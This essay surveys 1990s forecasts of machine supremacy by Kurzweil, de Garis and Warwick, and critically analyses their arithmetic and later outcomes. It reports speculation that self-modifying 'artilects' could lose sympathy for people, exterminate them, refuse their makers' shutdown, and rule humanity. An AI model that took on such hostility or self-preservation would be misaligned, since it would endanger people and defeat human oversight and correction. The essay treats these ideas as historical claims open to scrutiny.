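# Kurzweil, de Garis and Warwick: popular forecasts of machine supremacy in the 1990s

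## What did Kurzweil, de Garis and Warwick predict in the 1990s?

In the 1990s, three technologists told a wide public that machines would become more intelligent than people within decades. Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor, expected people to merge with the machines. Hugo de Garis, an Australian researcher in artificial intelligence (AI) who worked in Japan, expected a war over whether to build them. Kevin Warwick, a British professor of cybernetics (the study of control and communication in machines and living things), expected robots to rule. All three believed that nothing in principle kept machine intelligence below the human level. They disagreed about what would happen once machines passed that level and what people should do before then.

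### Three careers

Kurzweil made his name with reading machines. In 1974 he founded Kurzweil Computer Products, which developed the first software that could recognise printed text in any normal typeface; earlier scanners could handle only a few. He decided its best use was to help blind people, and in January 1976 he presented the Kurzweil Reading Machine, a tabletop-sized device that scanned a page and spoke the words aloud. He later founded companies that made music synthesizers and speech-recognition software, and the speech software reached the market in 1987. Reading print and recognising speech are both problems of pattern recognition, which Kurzweil came to regard as one of the two main components of intelligence, along with the representation of knowledge.

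De Garis moved into AI from theoretical physics and took his doctorate in Brussels in the early 1990s. From 1993 to 2000 he worked at ATR, a telecommunications research institute near Kyoto, where he headed a team called the Brain Builder Group. The "brains" were neural networks, which are computing systems made of many simple connected units, loosely modelled on brain cells. Each unit adds up the signals it receives, giving some connections more weight than others, and sends out a signal that depends on the total. What the network does depends on the pattern and strength of its connections. Engineers usually find good strengths by training the network, which means showing it examples and letting a program adjust the connections until the answers improve.

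De Garis preferred to evolve his networks. He described the procedure in an article for Times Higher Education. A computer generates a population of random circuits and scores each one's performance. It discards the low scorers and copies the instructions for the high scorers, with random changes. About 99% of changes make a circuit worse, but occasionally a changed copy outperforms its parent and spreads through the population. After hundreds of generations, the circuits can do the job quite well. An American firm, Genobyte, designed a computer for this work, the CAM-Brain Machine, which could evolve a module of more than 1,000 artificial neurons in about a second. De Garis planned to join 64,000 modules into an "artificial brain" of 75 million neurons and use it to control a robot kitten.

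A human brain has roughly 86 billion neurons, so the kitten's would have had less than a thousandth as many. Evolution also supplied only the modules. People still had to decide what each module should do and how to connect them, and they had hardly started. According to a biography of de Garis from the Krasnow Institute, a research centre at George Mason University in Virginia, around 1999 the machine had just been delivered and the design of the kitten's brain was about to begin "in earnest". In *ATR's Billion Neuron Artificial Brain Project* (1997), de Garis had set a much higher target, expecting to finish a brain of a billion neurons by 2001.

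Warwick left school at 16 for an apprenticeship with British Telecom, later earned a doctorate at Imperial College London, and became professor of cybernetics at the University of Reading. Much of his early research dealt with control systems that tune themselves while they run. By the 1990s the public knew him for his robots. He also became known for an experiment on himself in August 1998, when he had a small radio transmitter implanted under his skin that made doors, lights and heaters respond when he came near.

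### The forecasts in order

De Garis was the first of the three to publish, with the essay *What If AI Succeeds?* (de Garis, 1989). It appeared in June 1989 in *AI Magazine*, which reached AI researchers rather than the general public, and introduced the word "artilect", short for "artificial intellect", for a machine far more intelligent than people. De Garis predicted that within one human generation computers would have as many artificial neurons as the brain has neurons, and that within two generations researchers would have learned to use that capacity in brainlike ways. He asked for a world conference on the subject.

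In *The 21st. Century Artilect*, a companion essay written in May 1989 for a philosophy journal, de Garis (1990) predicted that artilects would be built "20 to 50 years from now", or between about 2009 and 2039. He expected a fight between camps he called "Cosmists", who would let artilects evolve freely, and "Terras", later "Terrans", who would stop them. He also called for a new branch of applied moral philosophy, and argued that the prospect of artilects was reason enough to set up a skeleton world government within a generation.

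Kurzweil's first book, *The Age of Intelligent Machines*, also came out in 1990. It combines a history of AI, essays by other experts, and forecasts. Kurzweil predicted that sometime between 2020 and 2070 a machine would pass the Turing test, in which a judge converses by text and tries to tell a machine from a person. He expected the result to be so clear that no reasonable person who knew the field would dispute it. He was vaguer about when machines would surpass people altogether, placing it "decades or centuries" ahead.

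Warwick gave his forecast in September 1995 at the annual meeting of the British Association, a society that promotes science. Connor (1995) reported in *Machines 'could take over planet'*, for *The Independent*, that Warwick expected a computer to match some human thinking abilities within 50 years and thought a more intelligent form of life could begin to take over the planet by the end of the 21st century. Warwick presented this as a possibility, telling the meeting that "it would be crazy to say it can't happen."

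Eighteen months later Warwick treated the possibility as a near-certainty. His book *March of the Machines* appeared on 6 March 1997 with the subtitle *Why the New Race of Robots Will Rule the World*. According to its jacket text, robots already had the brain power of insects, would have that of cats within five years, and would be more intelligent than humans in ten to 50 years. In *Come in humans, your time is up*, an article published the day after the book, Warwick (1997) gave no year, only "the not too distant future", but told readers that once machines reached the human level people must be ready for "a life of slavery". His dates for the takeover itself varied. In Marshall's *in half century computers rule world*, an interview in the trade magazine *Computing*, he predicted that humans could be at the mercy of computers by 2050, half a century earlier than he had suggested in 1995.

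De Garis reached a wider audience in the same year, when the technology magazine *Wired* interviewed him in August and again in December. *Artilects and Cosmists vs Terrans* (Finney, 1997) summarised the August interview for an internet mailing list on the day it appeared. De Garis now described the race to build artilects as a main form of competition in the coming century, alongside a race in nanotechnology, the engineering of matter at the scale of molecules. He had also set a later date for the most powerful machines, writing in a 1996 paper that people would confront an artilect vastly superior to the human brain late in the 21st century.

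The last of these forecasts was Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, which Viking published in January 1999. It made separate predictions for 2009, 2019, 2029 and 2099. He expected a $1,000 personal computer to match the speed and memory of a human brain by around 2020. By 2019 there would be reports of computers passing the Turing test, though not under rigorous conditions, and by 2029 machines would pass it routinely. His first book had given a 50-year range for passing the test, and 2029 was near the early end of that range. By 2099 people and computers would have merged.

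| | Date for human-level machines | Expected outcome | What he wanted done |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Kurzweil** | 1990: Turing test passed between 2020 and 2070. 1999: passed routinely by 2029 | Merger of people and machines by 2099 | Carry on, adopt the technology, and contain its dangers as people had contained those of nuclear power |
| **De Garis** | 1989: brain-sized networks within one generation, brainlike use of them within two. 1990: artilects in 20 to 50 years | War between Cosmists and Terrans | A world conference, a new moral philosophy and a skeleton world government, while his own brain-building went on |
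| **Warwick** | 1995: some human thinking abilities within 50 years. 1997: robots more intelligent than people in 10 to 50 years | Domination by machines | Add computing power to human brains, or else prepare to be ruled |

The three men were predicting different events, so their dates are less comparable than the table suggests. A machine can pass a Turing test without having a network the size of a brain, and a network that size may do nothing useful until somebody finds out how to organise it. De Garis allowed an extra generation for that step. Warwick's standard, "some of the thinking abilities of humans", is the loosest of the three, since pocket calculators met it in the 1970s if arithmetic counts as thinking.

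Warwick's and de Garis's recommendations also fit awkwardly with their predictions. Warwick told the meeting in 1995 that people would fall behind unless they found ways of "clipping extra power on to our brains", but his 1997 article contained no remedy. De Garis asked the world to debate whether to build artilects while inviting collaborators from any country to help him with the groundwork. In a statement that Eugene Leitl passed on to a mailing list in January 1997, de Garis wrote that "deep down" he was a Cosmist, and that it would be a tragedy if humanity never produced a vastly superior species.

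### Computers and robots at the time

The forecasts rested on one well-established trend, Moore's law, which is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Transistors are tiny electronic switches, and a chip with more of them can do more work. In his *Times Higher Education* article, de Garis used a faster version in which performance doubles "every year or so", and expected it to hold for another 20 years. Doubling every year for 20 years multiplies performance about a millionfold, compared with about a thousandfold for doubling every two years. Kurzweil treated Moore's law as one case of a wider law of accelerating returns, his claim that evolutionary processes, including technology, speed up exponentially because each advance helps produce the next.

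Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, had already compared the growing power of computers with the power of the brain in *Mind Children* (1988), and did so again in *Robot* a decade later. According to Publishers Weekly's review of *Robot*, Moravec concluded that if the growth continued, engineers could build robots before 2050 that perceive, adapt and think much like human beings.

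Hardware was improving much faster than the machines' abilities. AI had boomed in the 1980s, when the US Department of Defense paid for research on "smart" weapons and investors backed companies selling AI software. By March 1999 nearly all those companies had disappeared, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Are Computers on a Pathway to Replace the Human Species?*. Robots did narrow jobs in orderly places. Manufacturers wanted mechanical arms and hands for particular tasks and had little use for general intelligence. Kurzweil himself had written in 1990 that effective household robot servants would probably not arrive until early in the twenty-first century.

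Warwick's own robots still had far to go. In one experiment, a small robot at Reading, controlled by a neural network, learned to move around without bumping into things, then passed on what it had learned over the internet to a robot in Buffalo, New York. The *Guinness Book of Records* listed this as the first robot learning experiment to use the internet. The publisher's description of Warwick's *March of the Machines* makes much grander claims, crediting him with robots that communicate in their own language, teach each other lessons and "behave as they wish" towards people. Steering around obstacles was a real result, and teaching one robot through another was an original idea, but the robots were still a long way from being able to tidy a room.

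Chess gave the public a more impressive example. In February 1996 Deep Blue, a chess computer built by IBM, won the first game of a match against the world champion, Garry Kasparov, but Kasparov won the match 4–2. IBM improved the machine, and in May 1997 it won a six-game rematch 3.5–2.5. Kurzweil had predicted in 1990 that a computer would be world champion by 2000, and the result helped his reputation as a forecaster. Warwick had said in 1995 that machines could already beat some of the best chess players, and his book had come out two months before Kasparov lost.

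Deep Blue owed its strength mainly to speed. It examined some 200 million positions a second and judged them by rules its engineers had worked out with the help of chess masters. It was not a neural network like those de Garis was evolving, and it could only play chess. The match was good evidence that enough computing power could beat the best human at a well-defined task, but much weaker evidence about tasks nobody knew how to define as precisely, such as holding a conversation or finding one's way around a strange kitchen.

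### Forecasts for a general audience

These forecasts were popular in the sense that the three men took them directly to the public, in trade books, magazines and broadcasts. Viking, which published Kurzweil's second book, and Century, which published Warwick's, sold to general readers. Andrew's *In the Mind of the Machine* (1999) reviewed a slightly revised edition of Warwick's book in the cybernetics journal *Kybernetes* and noted how much publicity Warwick's views and robots had received in the press and on BBC television and radio. That October, Salon (1999) described him as the futurist the British news media were most likely to quote. De Garis published no book until 2005 and depended on interviews, his website and his own articles, but the Krasnow Institute's biography credits him with hundreds of media reports around the world.

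In the United States too, more than 300 people attended a symposium at Indiana University on 6 March 1999 titled "Intelligent Machines: The End of Humanity?", according to the Los Angeles Times. The near-simultaneous publication of Kurzweil's book, Moravec's *Robot* and a third book by Neil Gershenfeld of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had prompted the event.

The forecasts drew much of their attention from who made them. Kurzweil had built machines that blind people used every day, and in 1999 he received the National Medal of Technology, the highest US honour for technology. Warwick held a university chair, and de Garis ran a laboratory with a brain-building machine on order. Readers had good reason to trust them on what computers could do at the time and how fast the hardware was improving. But people who had built reading machines or evolved circuits were less able to judge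 when a machine would think like a person, and they had no special knowledge of how governments, armies or the machines themselves would then behave.

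## How did Kurzweil calculate when computers would match the brain?

Kurzweil estimated how many calculations a brain performs each second, then worked out when a cheap computer would perform as many. He published the full calculation in 1999, in his second book on AI. His first, from 1990, included a similar but rougher comparison.

### The 1990 book

*The Age of Intelligent Machines* includes 19 guest essays, with contributions from the philosopher Daniel Dennett and the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky. The Association of American Publishers named it the most outstanding computer science book of the year. In the New York Times, however, Jay Garfield found Kurzweil "clear, current and informative" on subjects he had worked on but "sloppy and vague" on philosophy, logic and psychology. Linda Strauss objected in an academic journal that Kurzweil relied on the Turing test because he had no definition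 of intelligence and so could not define AI.

The book's best-known forecast, that a computer would be chess champion by 2000 (later accounts sometimes give 1998), came true early. Chess suited this kind of prediction because a program that searches more positions generally plays better. Kurzweil recognised that many problems are different. He put the board game go and pattern recognition, on which he thought AI depended, in a harder class for which no single formula works.

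He also compared the speeds of brains and computers. He estimated that human vision needed the equivalent of 100 trillion multiplications a second, while a typical personal computer of the time could do 100,000. He expected parallel processing, in which many processors work at once, to close that billionfold gap, but he accepted that exponential trends do not last for ever.

### The law of accelerating returns

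Kurzweil argued in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) that computing power would grow exponentially and "essentially without limit".

Kurzweil argued that the more disorder a process contains, the longer the wait between its important events. The universe has become more disordered since the Big Bang, so its milestones come further and further apart. Evolution, by contrast, accumulates order, which Kurzweil defined as information that fits a purpose, such as survival. Each gain in order helps produce the next. DNA gave living things a record of earlier designs to build on, and engineers in the 1990s used computers to design better computers. Order therefore grows exponentially, and the milestones come closer together. Kurzweil regarded technology as a continuation of evolution and computation as the essence of order in technology, so he expected computing power to grow exponentially too.

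As evidence, Kurzweil charted how many calculations per second $1,000 would buy on 49 calculating machines built between 1900 and 1998. He used a scale on which steady exponential growth forms a straight line, and the points lay close to such a line, with a slight upward bend. Calculations per second per $1,000 doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by the late 1990s. The trend continued through five successive technologies: mechanical calculators, electrical relays, vacuum tubes, separate transistors, and the integrated circuits that Moore's law describes.

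Kurzweil concluded from this history that growth in computing power would outlast Moore's law. He expected the law to fail by about 2020, when the insulating layers in transistors would be only a few atoms thick. He predicted that a sixth technology would then take over, as a new one had each time before. His candidates included chips with many stacked layers, computers that used light or DNA, and circuits made from carbon nanotubes. He did not rely on quantum computers for his projections.

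Kurzweil knew the standard objection that exponential growth usually stops, as when rabbits introduced to Australia multiply until they meet a predator or the limits of their environment. He replied that an evolutionary process needs only its own growing order and the disorder around it, and that neither can run out.

The chart is better evidence than this reply. It shows that growth in computing continued through four changes of technology, which is a good reason to take a fifth seriously. But there is no unit for measuring how well information fits a purpose, so nobody can check whether order in general grows exponentially. Computing also needs things that can run out, such as money, electricity and customers. Kurzweil mentioned the view of Randy Isaac, IBM's head of basic science, that Moore's law was just a set of industry expectations and goals. If Isaac was right, the trend would last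 only as long as companies found it worth paying for.

### The brain calculation

Kurzweil's estimate for the brain takes two multiplications:

- 100 billion neurons × 1,000 connections each = 100 trillion connections
- 100 trillion connections × 200 calculations a second = 20 million billion calculations a second, or 2 × 10<sup>16</sup>

Kurzweil based his estimate for computers on chips designed to run neural networks. In 1997, $2,000 worth of them could perform about 2 billion connection calculations a second. By his estimate, the brain was 10 million times faster. Doubling the chips' speed 23 times would multiply it by about 8.4 million, nearly closing the gap, and at one doubling a year this would take until 2020.

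Kurzweil's arithmetic is sound apart from a small slip. He began with $2,000 of chips but gave 2020 as the date for a $1,000 computer, and halving the price takes one more doubling. He separately estimated 2025 for an ordinary personal computer, which is less efficient at this kind of work.

The yearly doubling is a larger problem. Kurzweil accepted Moore's law, in which the number of transistors on a chip doubles every two years, but added that smaller transistors also switch faster. Twice as many transistors working at twice the speed do four times the work, and quadrupling every two years is the same as doubling every year. A good desktop processor in 1997 ran at about 300 million cycles a second, and doubling every two years would have taken it past 600 billion by 2019. But speeds levelled off at a few billion in the mid-2000s, largely because faster processors got too hot.

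Kurzweil's estimate of the brain's computing power is also uncertain, but errors in it change the date relatively little. He noted that other estimates were between 10 and 1,000 times lower than his. If the brain instead does 100 times more than he thought, computers need between six and seven more doublings to match it, which moves the date only from 2020 to 2027. In a panel discussion published in 2000, he said that even a billionfold error would delay the date by only a quarter of a century, though at one doubling a year the delay would be 30 years. The pace of doubling affects the date much more. If computing power doubles every two years, his original figure for the brain gives a date of about 2043.

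The calculation also leaves out software. Kurzweil said an intelligent machine would need the right methods, knowledge, and enough computing power, but he had a trend line only for computing power. He expected researchers to find many of the methods by scanning brains and copying their design, and he allowed nine years between the hardware in 2020 and machines that routinely passed the Turing test in 2029. In *The Singularity*, a talk for the online science magazine Edge, he acknowledged that whether the software would be ready was "more controversial" than whether the hardware would.

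Engineers developed the software by training very large neural networks on enormous amounts of text and images, with little help from brain scans. Kurzweil was right that neural networks would become powerful once computers were fast enough, but mostly wrong about how people would learn to build them.

### How the dated forecasts turned out

The 1999 book contains well over 200 separate predictions for 2009 and 2019 alone. These are a few of the clearer ones:

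| Year | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| **2009** | Computers routinely have wireless connections | True |
| **2009** | People create most text by dictation | False: they still typed |
| **2009** | A company based in the north-western part of the US is worth over $1 trillion | Ten years early: Microsoft reached this value in 2019 |
| **2019** | Speech translation is routinely available for most common language pairs | Largely true, on phones |
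| **2019** | Household cleaning robots are everywhere and reliable | Mostly false: some homes had robot vacuum cleaners |
| **2019** | Life expectancy exceeds 100 | False: it was about 73 worldwide |
| **2029** | Computers routinely pass apparently valid Turing tests, though people still dispute the results | Not yet due |
| **2029** | $1,000 buys the computing capacity of 1,000 brains | Not yet due |

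The 2019 hardware forecast is harder to score. The book's table of contents gives the price of a computer that matches the brain as $1,000, but the chapter on 2019 gives $4,000, or about $6,000 after inflation. *Kurzweil's Bad Predictions About 2019* (2019), a critical post on the blog Future and Cosmos, compared this with an Apple iMac Pro that cost over $10,000 and performed 11 trillion calculations a second. The blogger estimated that the iMac was about 1,000 times too slow, though dividing Kurzweil's figure for the brain's speed by the iMac's gives about 1,800.

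That comparison is too harsh, because Kurzweil based his date on the simple calculations that neural networks use. By 2019 a $1,200 graphics card could do roughly 100 trillion of those a second. Five such cards would have cost $6,000 and reached about one-fortieth of his figure. At his own rate of growth, that is a delay of five to six years.

In 2010, Kurzweil reviewed his own forecasts for 2009 and counted 127 of 147 as correct, or 86%. Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, wanted an independent check. In *Assessing Kurzweil*, Armstrong (2013) split the chapter on 2009 into 172 statements and asked volunteers to rate them on a five-point scale from true to false. Armstrong reports that nine people took part, each rating the statements in a different random order. A second group of volunteers, recruited through a website called Youtopia,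 rated the forecasts much less favourably than the first.

Armstrong repeated the exercise for 2019 with 105 statements and 34 volunteers, who made 3,078 ratings. The volunteers used the same five-point scale, as set out in the instructions in *Assessing Kurzweil's 1999 predictions for 2019* (2020). The results, reported by the technology news site Slashdot, were considerably worse.

| Who rated the forecasts | Year of forecasts | True or weakly true | False or weakly false |
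|---|---|---|---|
| **Kurzweil** | 2009 | 86% | Not comparable |
| **Armstrong's nine volunteers** | 2009 | 42% | 46% |
| **Youtopia volunteers** | 2009 | 30% | 57% |
| **Armstrong's 34 volunteers** | 2019 | 24% | 67% |

Kurzweil and the volunteers disagree partly because his wording was vague. He wrote that technologies would be "common" or "routine". One reader may take that to mean that most people use them, while another may only require that shops sell them. Kurzweil and Armstrong also divided the text differently. Kurzweil wrote that intelligent roads would be in use for long journeys and that local roads would still be mostly conventional, and Armstrong counted these as separate predictions. The first was false and the second was true, so a safe forecast that succeeded offset a bold one that failed.

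Splitting the text into separate statements also counted some mistakes more than once. The volunteers all agreed that five of the 2019 statements were false, and all five concerned virtual reality or three-dimensional calls, so one wrong idea about how people would communicate counted against Kurzweil several times. The statement they rated most accurate was that an underclass would still exist. The percentages don't measure how difficult the forecasts were, and Armstrong had no set of rival predictions from 1999 to compare them with. He still concluded that Kurzweil was an acceptable forecaster and very poor at assessing himself, which seems fair for the 2009 forecasts but generous for the 2019 ones.

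### The Turing test and the 2029 forecast

Kurzweil forecast that computers would pass loosely judged Turing tests by 2019. This came true in 2014, at an event Kevin Warwick organised in London. A chatbot posing as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy convinced 10 of 30 judges that it was human in five-minute conversations, and the University of Reading announced that it had passed the test.

Later programs did much better. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen had each judge exchange messages with a person and a program for five minutes and then decide which was the person. Judges chose OpenAI's GPT-4.5 over the real person 73% of the time when the researchers told it to play a particular kind of character, and much less often without those instructions.

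In 2002 Mitch Kapor, who founded the software company Lotus, bet Kurzweil $20,000 that no machine would pass a stricter version of the Turing test by the end of 2029. Three judges each interview the computer and three people, spending two hours with each, so five-minute tests cannot settle the bet. The computer must convince at least two judges that it is human, and must also rank as at least as human as two of the three people.

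Long interviews are harder for programs because a judge has more chances to catch an odd mistake. But programs improved so much between 2014 and 2025 that Kurzweil has a good chance of winning.

### What reviewers made of it

John Casti, a mathematician at the Santa Fe Institute, recommended the book to readers of *Nature* in *Exit Homo sapiens, stage left* (1999). He accepted the law of accelerating returns and wrote that all the available evidence "supports it completely". The evidence was much stronger for computers than for evolution or technology in general.

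Philosophers were harder to persuade. In *Hello, HAL*, a January 1999 review of three books on AI for the New York Times, Colin McGinn called Kurzweil's the best of them but did not believe that computation alone could make a machine conscious. Diane Proudfoot, in *Science*, found fault with both Kurzweil's history and his philosophy.

The harshest criticism came from John Searle, a philosopher at the University of California, Berkeley, who used a version of his Chinese Room argument. Searle imagines a man who knows no Chinese, alone in a room with a book of rules for matching symbols. People outside pass him questions in Chinese, and by following the rules he produces answers that convince them he speaks the language, though he doesn't understand a word. A computer also follows rules for handling symbols, so Searle concludes that running a program cannot by itself produce understanding.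 For Kurzweil's book, he changed the example to chess, and the man wins games without knowing that the symbols stand for chess pieces.

The New York Review of Books published Kurzweil's reply and Searle's answer on 20 May 1999. Kurzweil argued that the man in Searle's Chinese room is only part of a system, and that the whole system understands, including the program and the billions of notes the man would need to make. He compared the man to one of his own neurons, none of which understood English even though he did. Searle answered that the system does not understand either, because neither it nor the man has any way to get from the symbols to their meanings.

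Searle and Kurzweil also disagreed about what it would take to copy a brain. Searle had pointed out that a computer simulation of a stomach cannot digest a pizza. Kurzweil said that a well-designed artificial stomach could, and that he was proposing the equivalent for the brain. Searle agreed that an artificial brain might be conscious if it had the same power to cause consciousness as a real one, but he denied that running the right program would be enough to give it that power.

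In his *Letter re. John Searle's review of Ray Kurzweil* (1999), Moravec took Kurzweil's side. He estimated that the man in Searle's Chinese room would need perhaps 50,000 years to produce each second of intelligent conversation, and argued that the understanding would lie in the changing patterns of symbols in the man's huge pile of notes. A machine that could attribute beliefs and feelings to others could also attribute them to itself, and he thought this would give it an inner life. Moravec accepted that if consciousness depends on how one interprets a pattern, some very complicated interpretation might find it in the moving particles of a rock. He did not think this refuted the idea, though many readers would consider it a serious objection.

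Searle's objection affects only some of the forecasts. The Chinese Room argument assumes that the machine's answers are convincing, so it gives no reason to doubt that a machine could translate speech, win at chess or pass the Turing test. It bears on whether such a machine would be conscious, but Kurzweil forecast that in 2029 machines would claim to be conscious and most people would believe them, which could happen even if the machines were not conscious. The objection most weakens his promise that people will live on as software, because if Searle is right, the copy might talk and act exactly like the original person without experiencing anything.

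### Bill Joy's alarm

Other readers believed the forecasts and were frightened by them. Bill Joy, a co-founder and chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, met Kurzweil at a conference in 1998 and read part of the book before it came out. His essay *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us* appeared in *Wired* in April 2000. Joy accepted that computers were likely to be a million times more powerful by 2030, which he thought would be enough for the machines Kurzweil and Moravec described.

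Joy worried most about robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology, because all three might produce things that could copy themselves. Building nuclear weapons takes rare materials and large facilities, but he feared that small groups might one day cause comparable destruction with little more than knowledge. He wanted researchers to give up the most dangerous lines of work, with inspections to verify it.

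Kurzweil had acknowledged these dangers in the book and still believed the potential gains were worth the risk, though he said he could not easily demonstrate this. When a character in one of the book's imaginary conversations asks whether he would risk humanity's survival for a "spiritual quest" to expand the mind, he replies, "Yeah, basically".

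## Why did de Garis expect a war over building godlike machines?

De Garis thought that some people would feel a duty to build artilects, that others would see this as a threat to everyone alive, and that the stakes would be too high for either side to give way. He set out the argument in his two essays of 1989 and repeated it to *Wired* in 1997. He expanded it into a manuscript, *The Artilect War*, which he posted on his website from 1999 and published as a book in 2005.

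The details of de Garis's forecast changed over the years, but the main steps stayed the same. Artilects become possible, and nobody can guarantee that they will stay friendly. Military rivalry prevents a ban. People divide into Cosmists and Terrans, and the Terrans attack while they still can.

### How powerful could an artilect be?

In *The Artilect War*, de Garis (2001) extrapolated Moore's law and expected that by about 2020 computers would be able to store one bit, a 0 or a 1, on a single atom. An apple contains roughly 10<sup>24</sup> atoms, so a computer of that size could hold about a trillion trillion bits.

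Ordinary circuits packed that tightly would get hot enough to explode, so de Garis turned to reversible computing. The physicist Rolf Landauer had found in the 1960s that computers give off heat when they erase information. A reversible computer avoids erasing anything by working out an answer, copying it, and then running the calculation backwards to where it started. De Garis concluded that such circuits could fill a solid object of any size, even an asteroid.

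De Garis's figures for the asteroid are inconsistent. In *Building Gods or Building Our Potential Exterminators?* (2001), he gave it 10<sup>36</sup> atoms, each switching between 0 and 1 about 10<sup>15</sup> times a second. Multiplying these gives 10<sup>51</sup> switches a second, but he wrote 10<sup>55</sup>, 10,000 times too high. A total of 10<sup>55</sup> would require 10<sup>40</sup> atoms, the number he had used in 1997 and still used in the manuscript. Both atom counts are too low for the object he described, since a rocky asteroid 200 kilometres across would contain more than 10<sup>44</sup> atoms.

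The slip makes little difference to his argument. He estimated that the human brain performs 10<sup>16</sup> switches a second, so even at the corrected speed, the asteroid-sized computer would be 10<sup>35</sup> times faster.

A bigger difficulty is the distance signals would have to travel. De Garis argued that artilects would think a million times faster than people because electronic signals travel about a million times faster than nerve signals. He calculated that an artilect could finish a four-year PhD in 30 seconds at that speed. But an asteroid 200 kilometres wide is also about a million times wider than a brain, so a signal would take roughly as long to cross it as a nerve signal takes to cross a brain. Small regions of the asteroid could think very fast, but the whole asteroid could not think that fast as a single mind.

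De Garis conceded in the 2001 essay that speed and size "do not automatically equate to massive intelligence", though he thought them necessary for it. He expected neuroscientists to supply the missing knowledge by exploring the brain with molecule-sized robots. He was confident they would succeed because nature already builds brains, as when a pregnant woman's body turns some of her food into a baby that will think. This is a good reason to believe that machines could match people, but it does not show that 10<sup>35</sup> times the computing power would produce 10<sup>35</sup> times the intelligence, or even what that would mean.

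### Why might artilects turn against people?

In his 1990 essay, de Garis compared artilects with atomic bombs, which have the "enormous advantage" of being stupid, so people control them. An artilect could experiment on its own structure and keep the changes that worked. Each improvement would make it better at finding the next, until it saw people as we see mice.

De Garis feared that an artilect's "moral circuits" might change as it modified itself. If materials ran short, an artilect that had lost its sympathy for people might decide to remove them because they consumed more than any other inferior species. He therefore had no faith in the Three Laws of Robotics, which the science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov invented to keep fictional robots from harming people. He thought no such code would be safe in a machine that made random changes to itself.

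De Garis also argued, more philosophically, that any mind must have some top-level structures that nothing higher in the mind evaluates. If a machine alters those structures, it has no obvious standard for deciding whether the change is an improvement. In biological evolution the standard is survival, and he thought artilects might have no other. He also wondered whether an artilect would let its makers switch it off after a failed experiment.

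However, a machine can judge a proposed change by the values it has now, and one that cares about people has a reason to reject any change that would stop it caring. It might still miss random changes or misjudge their effects. De Garis was therefore right that people could not be certain of an artilect's attitude, but that is a much weaker conclusion than saying it would become hostile.

De Garis also made the problem harder by defining artilects to exclude intelligent machines that remained obedient. He accepted that people would build obedient machines too, so his argument depends on somebody choosing to build machines that would not stay obedient.

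### Why couldn't governments ban them?

De Garis wrote in 1990 that only a world state could enforce a ban, and that none was likely to exist in time. He thought armies would keep paying for research in case a rival built smarter "soldier robots". By 2001 he had named the rivals as the United States and China. He expected public opposition to drive the research into secret military laboratories, which might prefer to hire Cosmists.

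De Garis also expected commercial demand to drive the development of smarter machines. He imagined families buying robots to clean, teach and keep them company, then replacing the robots every few years with smarter models. He thought owners would begin to worry only when the robots were nearly as intelligent as they were, and by then much of the world economy would depend on the industry.

This is one of the stronger parts of the argument, since a country that stops alone may fall behind. But rivalry makes a ban difficult but still possible, as the United States and the Soviet Union showed when they agreed to limit nuclear weapons while each was preparing to fight the other.

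De Garis later undermined this step in his argument himself. In *The Artilect War*, a 2008 conference paper summarising the book, he predicted that a global government would probably exist by mid-century and that the Terrans would seize it in a coup. Such a government could ban artilects decades before his war was due, so he would need to explain why it had not.

### Why would the Terrans strike first?

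The Terrans argue that because artilects might exterminate humanity and nobody can calculate the odds, the only way to remove the risk is never to build them. De Garis thought Terrans would accept killing millions of Cosmists to save billions of people. They would also have to strike before an artilect was built, because it would easily defeat them. The Cosmists would expect an attack and arm themselves.

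In 1990 de Garis considered letting the Cosmists leave for a distant planet and build their machines there. He doubted that Terran politicians would agree, because the artilects might return and overcome any defences on Earth. By 1997 he saw the plan as a cause of war. According to Finney, he expected the Terrans to pursue the Cosmists into space to destroy them, while the Cosmists raced to develop weapons. Moravec had imagined a similar departure but expected it to bring a period of peace.

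De Garis also rejected Kurzweil's solution, in which people merge with the machines. He thought it would work only if everyone changed at the same rate. He calculated that a grain of sugar, if each of its atoms could compute, would have trillions of times the computing capacity of a brain. To a Terran, a mother who added such a grain to her baby's brain would have killed the child and replaced it with an "artilect in human disguise". He expected Terrans to hate these "cyborgs" as much as they hated artilects, and to fear them more because they looked human.

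None of this makes a first strike inevitable. An attack makes sense only if it is likely to work, and de Garis expected the Cosmists to be ready for one. Terrans could also try laws, inspections, arrests or sabotage first. During the Cold War both sides feared annihilation, but neither launched a nuclear attack, largely because each expected the other to retaliate.

His evidence that people would divide so bitterly came from his lectures, where he asked audiences to vote. He had expected about 10% to be Cosmists, but usually 40% to 60% were. People who attend a talk on artificial brains are hardly typical of the public, and raising a hand requires no commitment. De Garis admitted in the manuscript that most people had mixed feelings and that he had drawn the two camps starkly "for dramatic effect".

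### Where did "gigadeath" come from?

In the 2001 essay, de Garis estimated that wars, purges and genocides had killed about 200 million people in the twentieth century. He reached his forecast of billions of deaths by extrapolating from that figure to the weapons of the late twenty-first century. A total for one century cannot show a trend by itself, and de Garis later raised his estimate of that total to 300 million in his 2008 paper.

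That paper also contained a graph of deaths in individual wars, with 1 million for the Napoleonic Wars, 20 million for the First World War, and 50 to 100 million for the Second. On these figures, deaths rose 50-fold to 100-fold in about 130 years. A second such rise would lead to a war in the 2070s that killed 2.5 to 10 billion people.

The arithmetic works, but the graph has only three points, and de Garis chose them. The Taiping Rebellion in China killed at least 20 million people in the 1850s and 1860s, about as many as the First World War, and including it would make the early part of the line much less regular. No war since 1945 has killed nearly as many people as the Second World War. Modern weapons could kill billions, as de Garis feared, but that danger comes from their number and power, and a line through three old wars is little evidence of whether anyone will use them.

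### Which side was de Garis on?

De Garis spent about ten years presenting both the Cosmist and Terran cases, until friends accused him of hypocrisy for asking humanity to choose when he would not. In 1997 he told *Wired* that he was "ultimately" a Cosmist. In the 2001 essay he answered, "I'm both." In the manuscript from the same year, he described himself as a Terran in public, because he was raising the alarm, and a Cosmist in private.

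De Garis explained his Cosmism with a story about a visitor who comes to Earth three billion years ago and alters all the bacteria so that they can never evolve into anything larger. There would then be no plants, animals or Beethoven. He thought that stopping at the human level would be a similar loss, and wrote that one artilect would be "worth" a trillion trillion trillion people. He admitted that this was monstrous in human terms.

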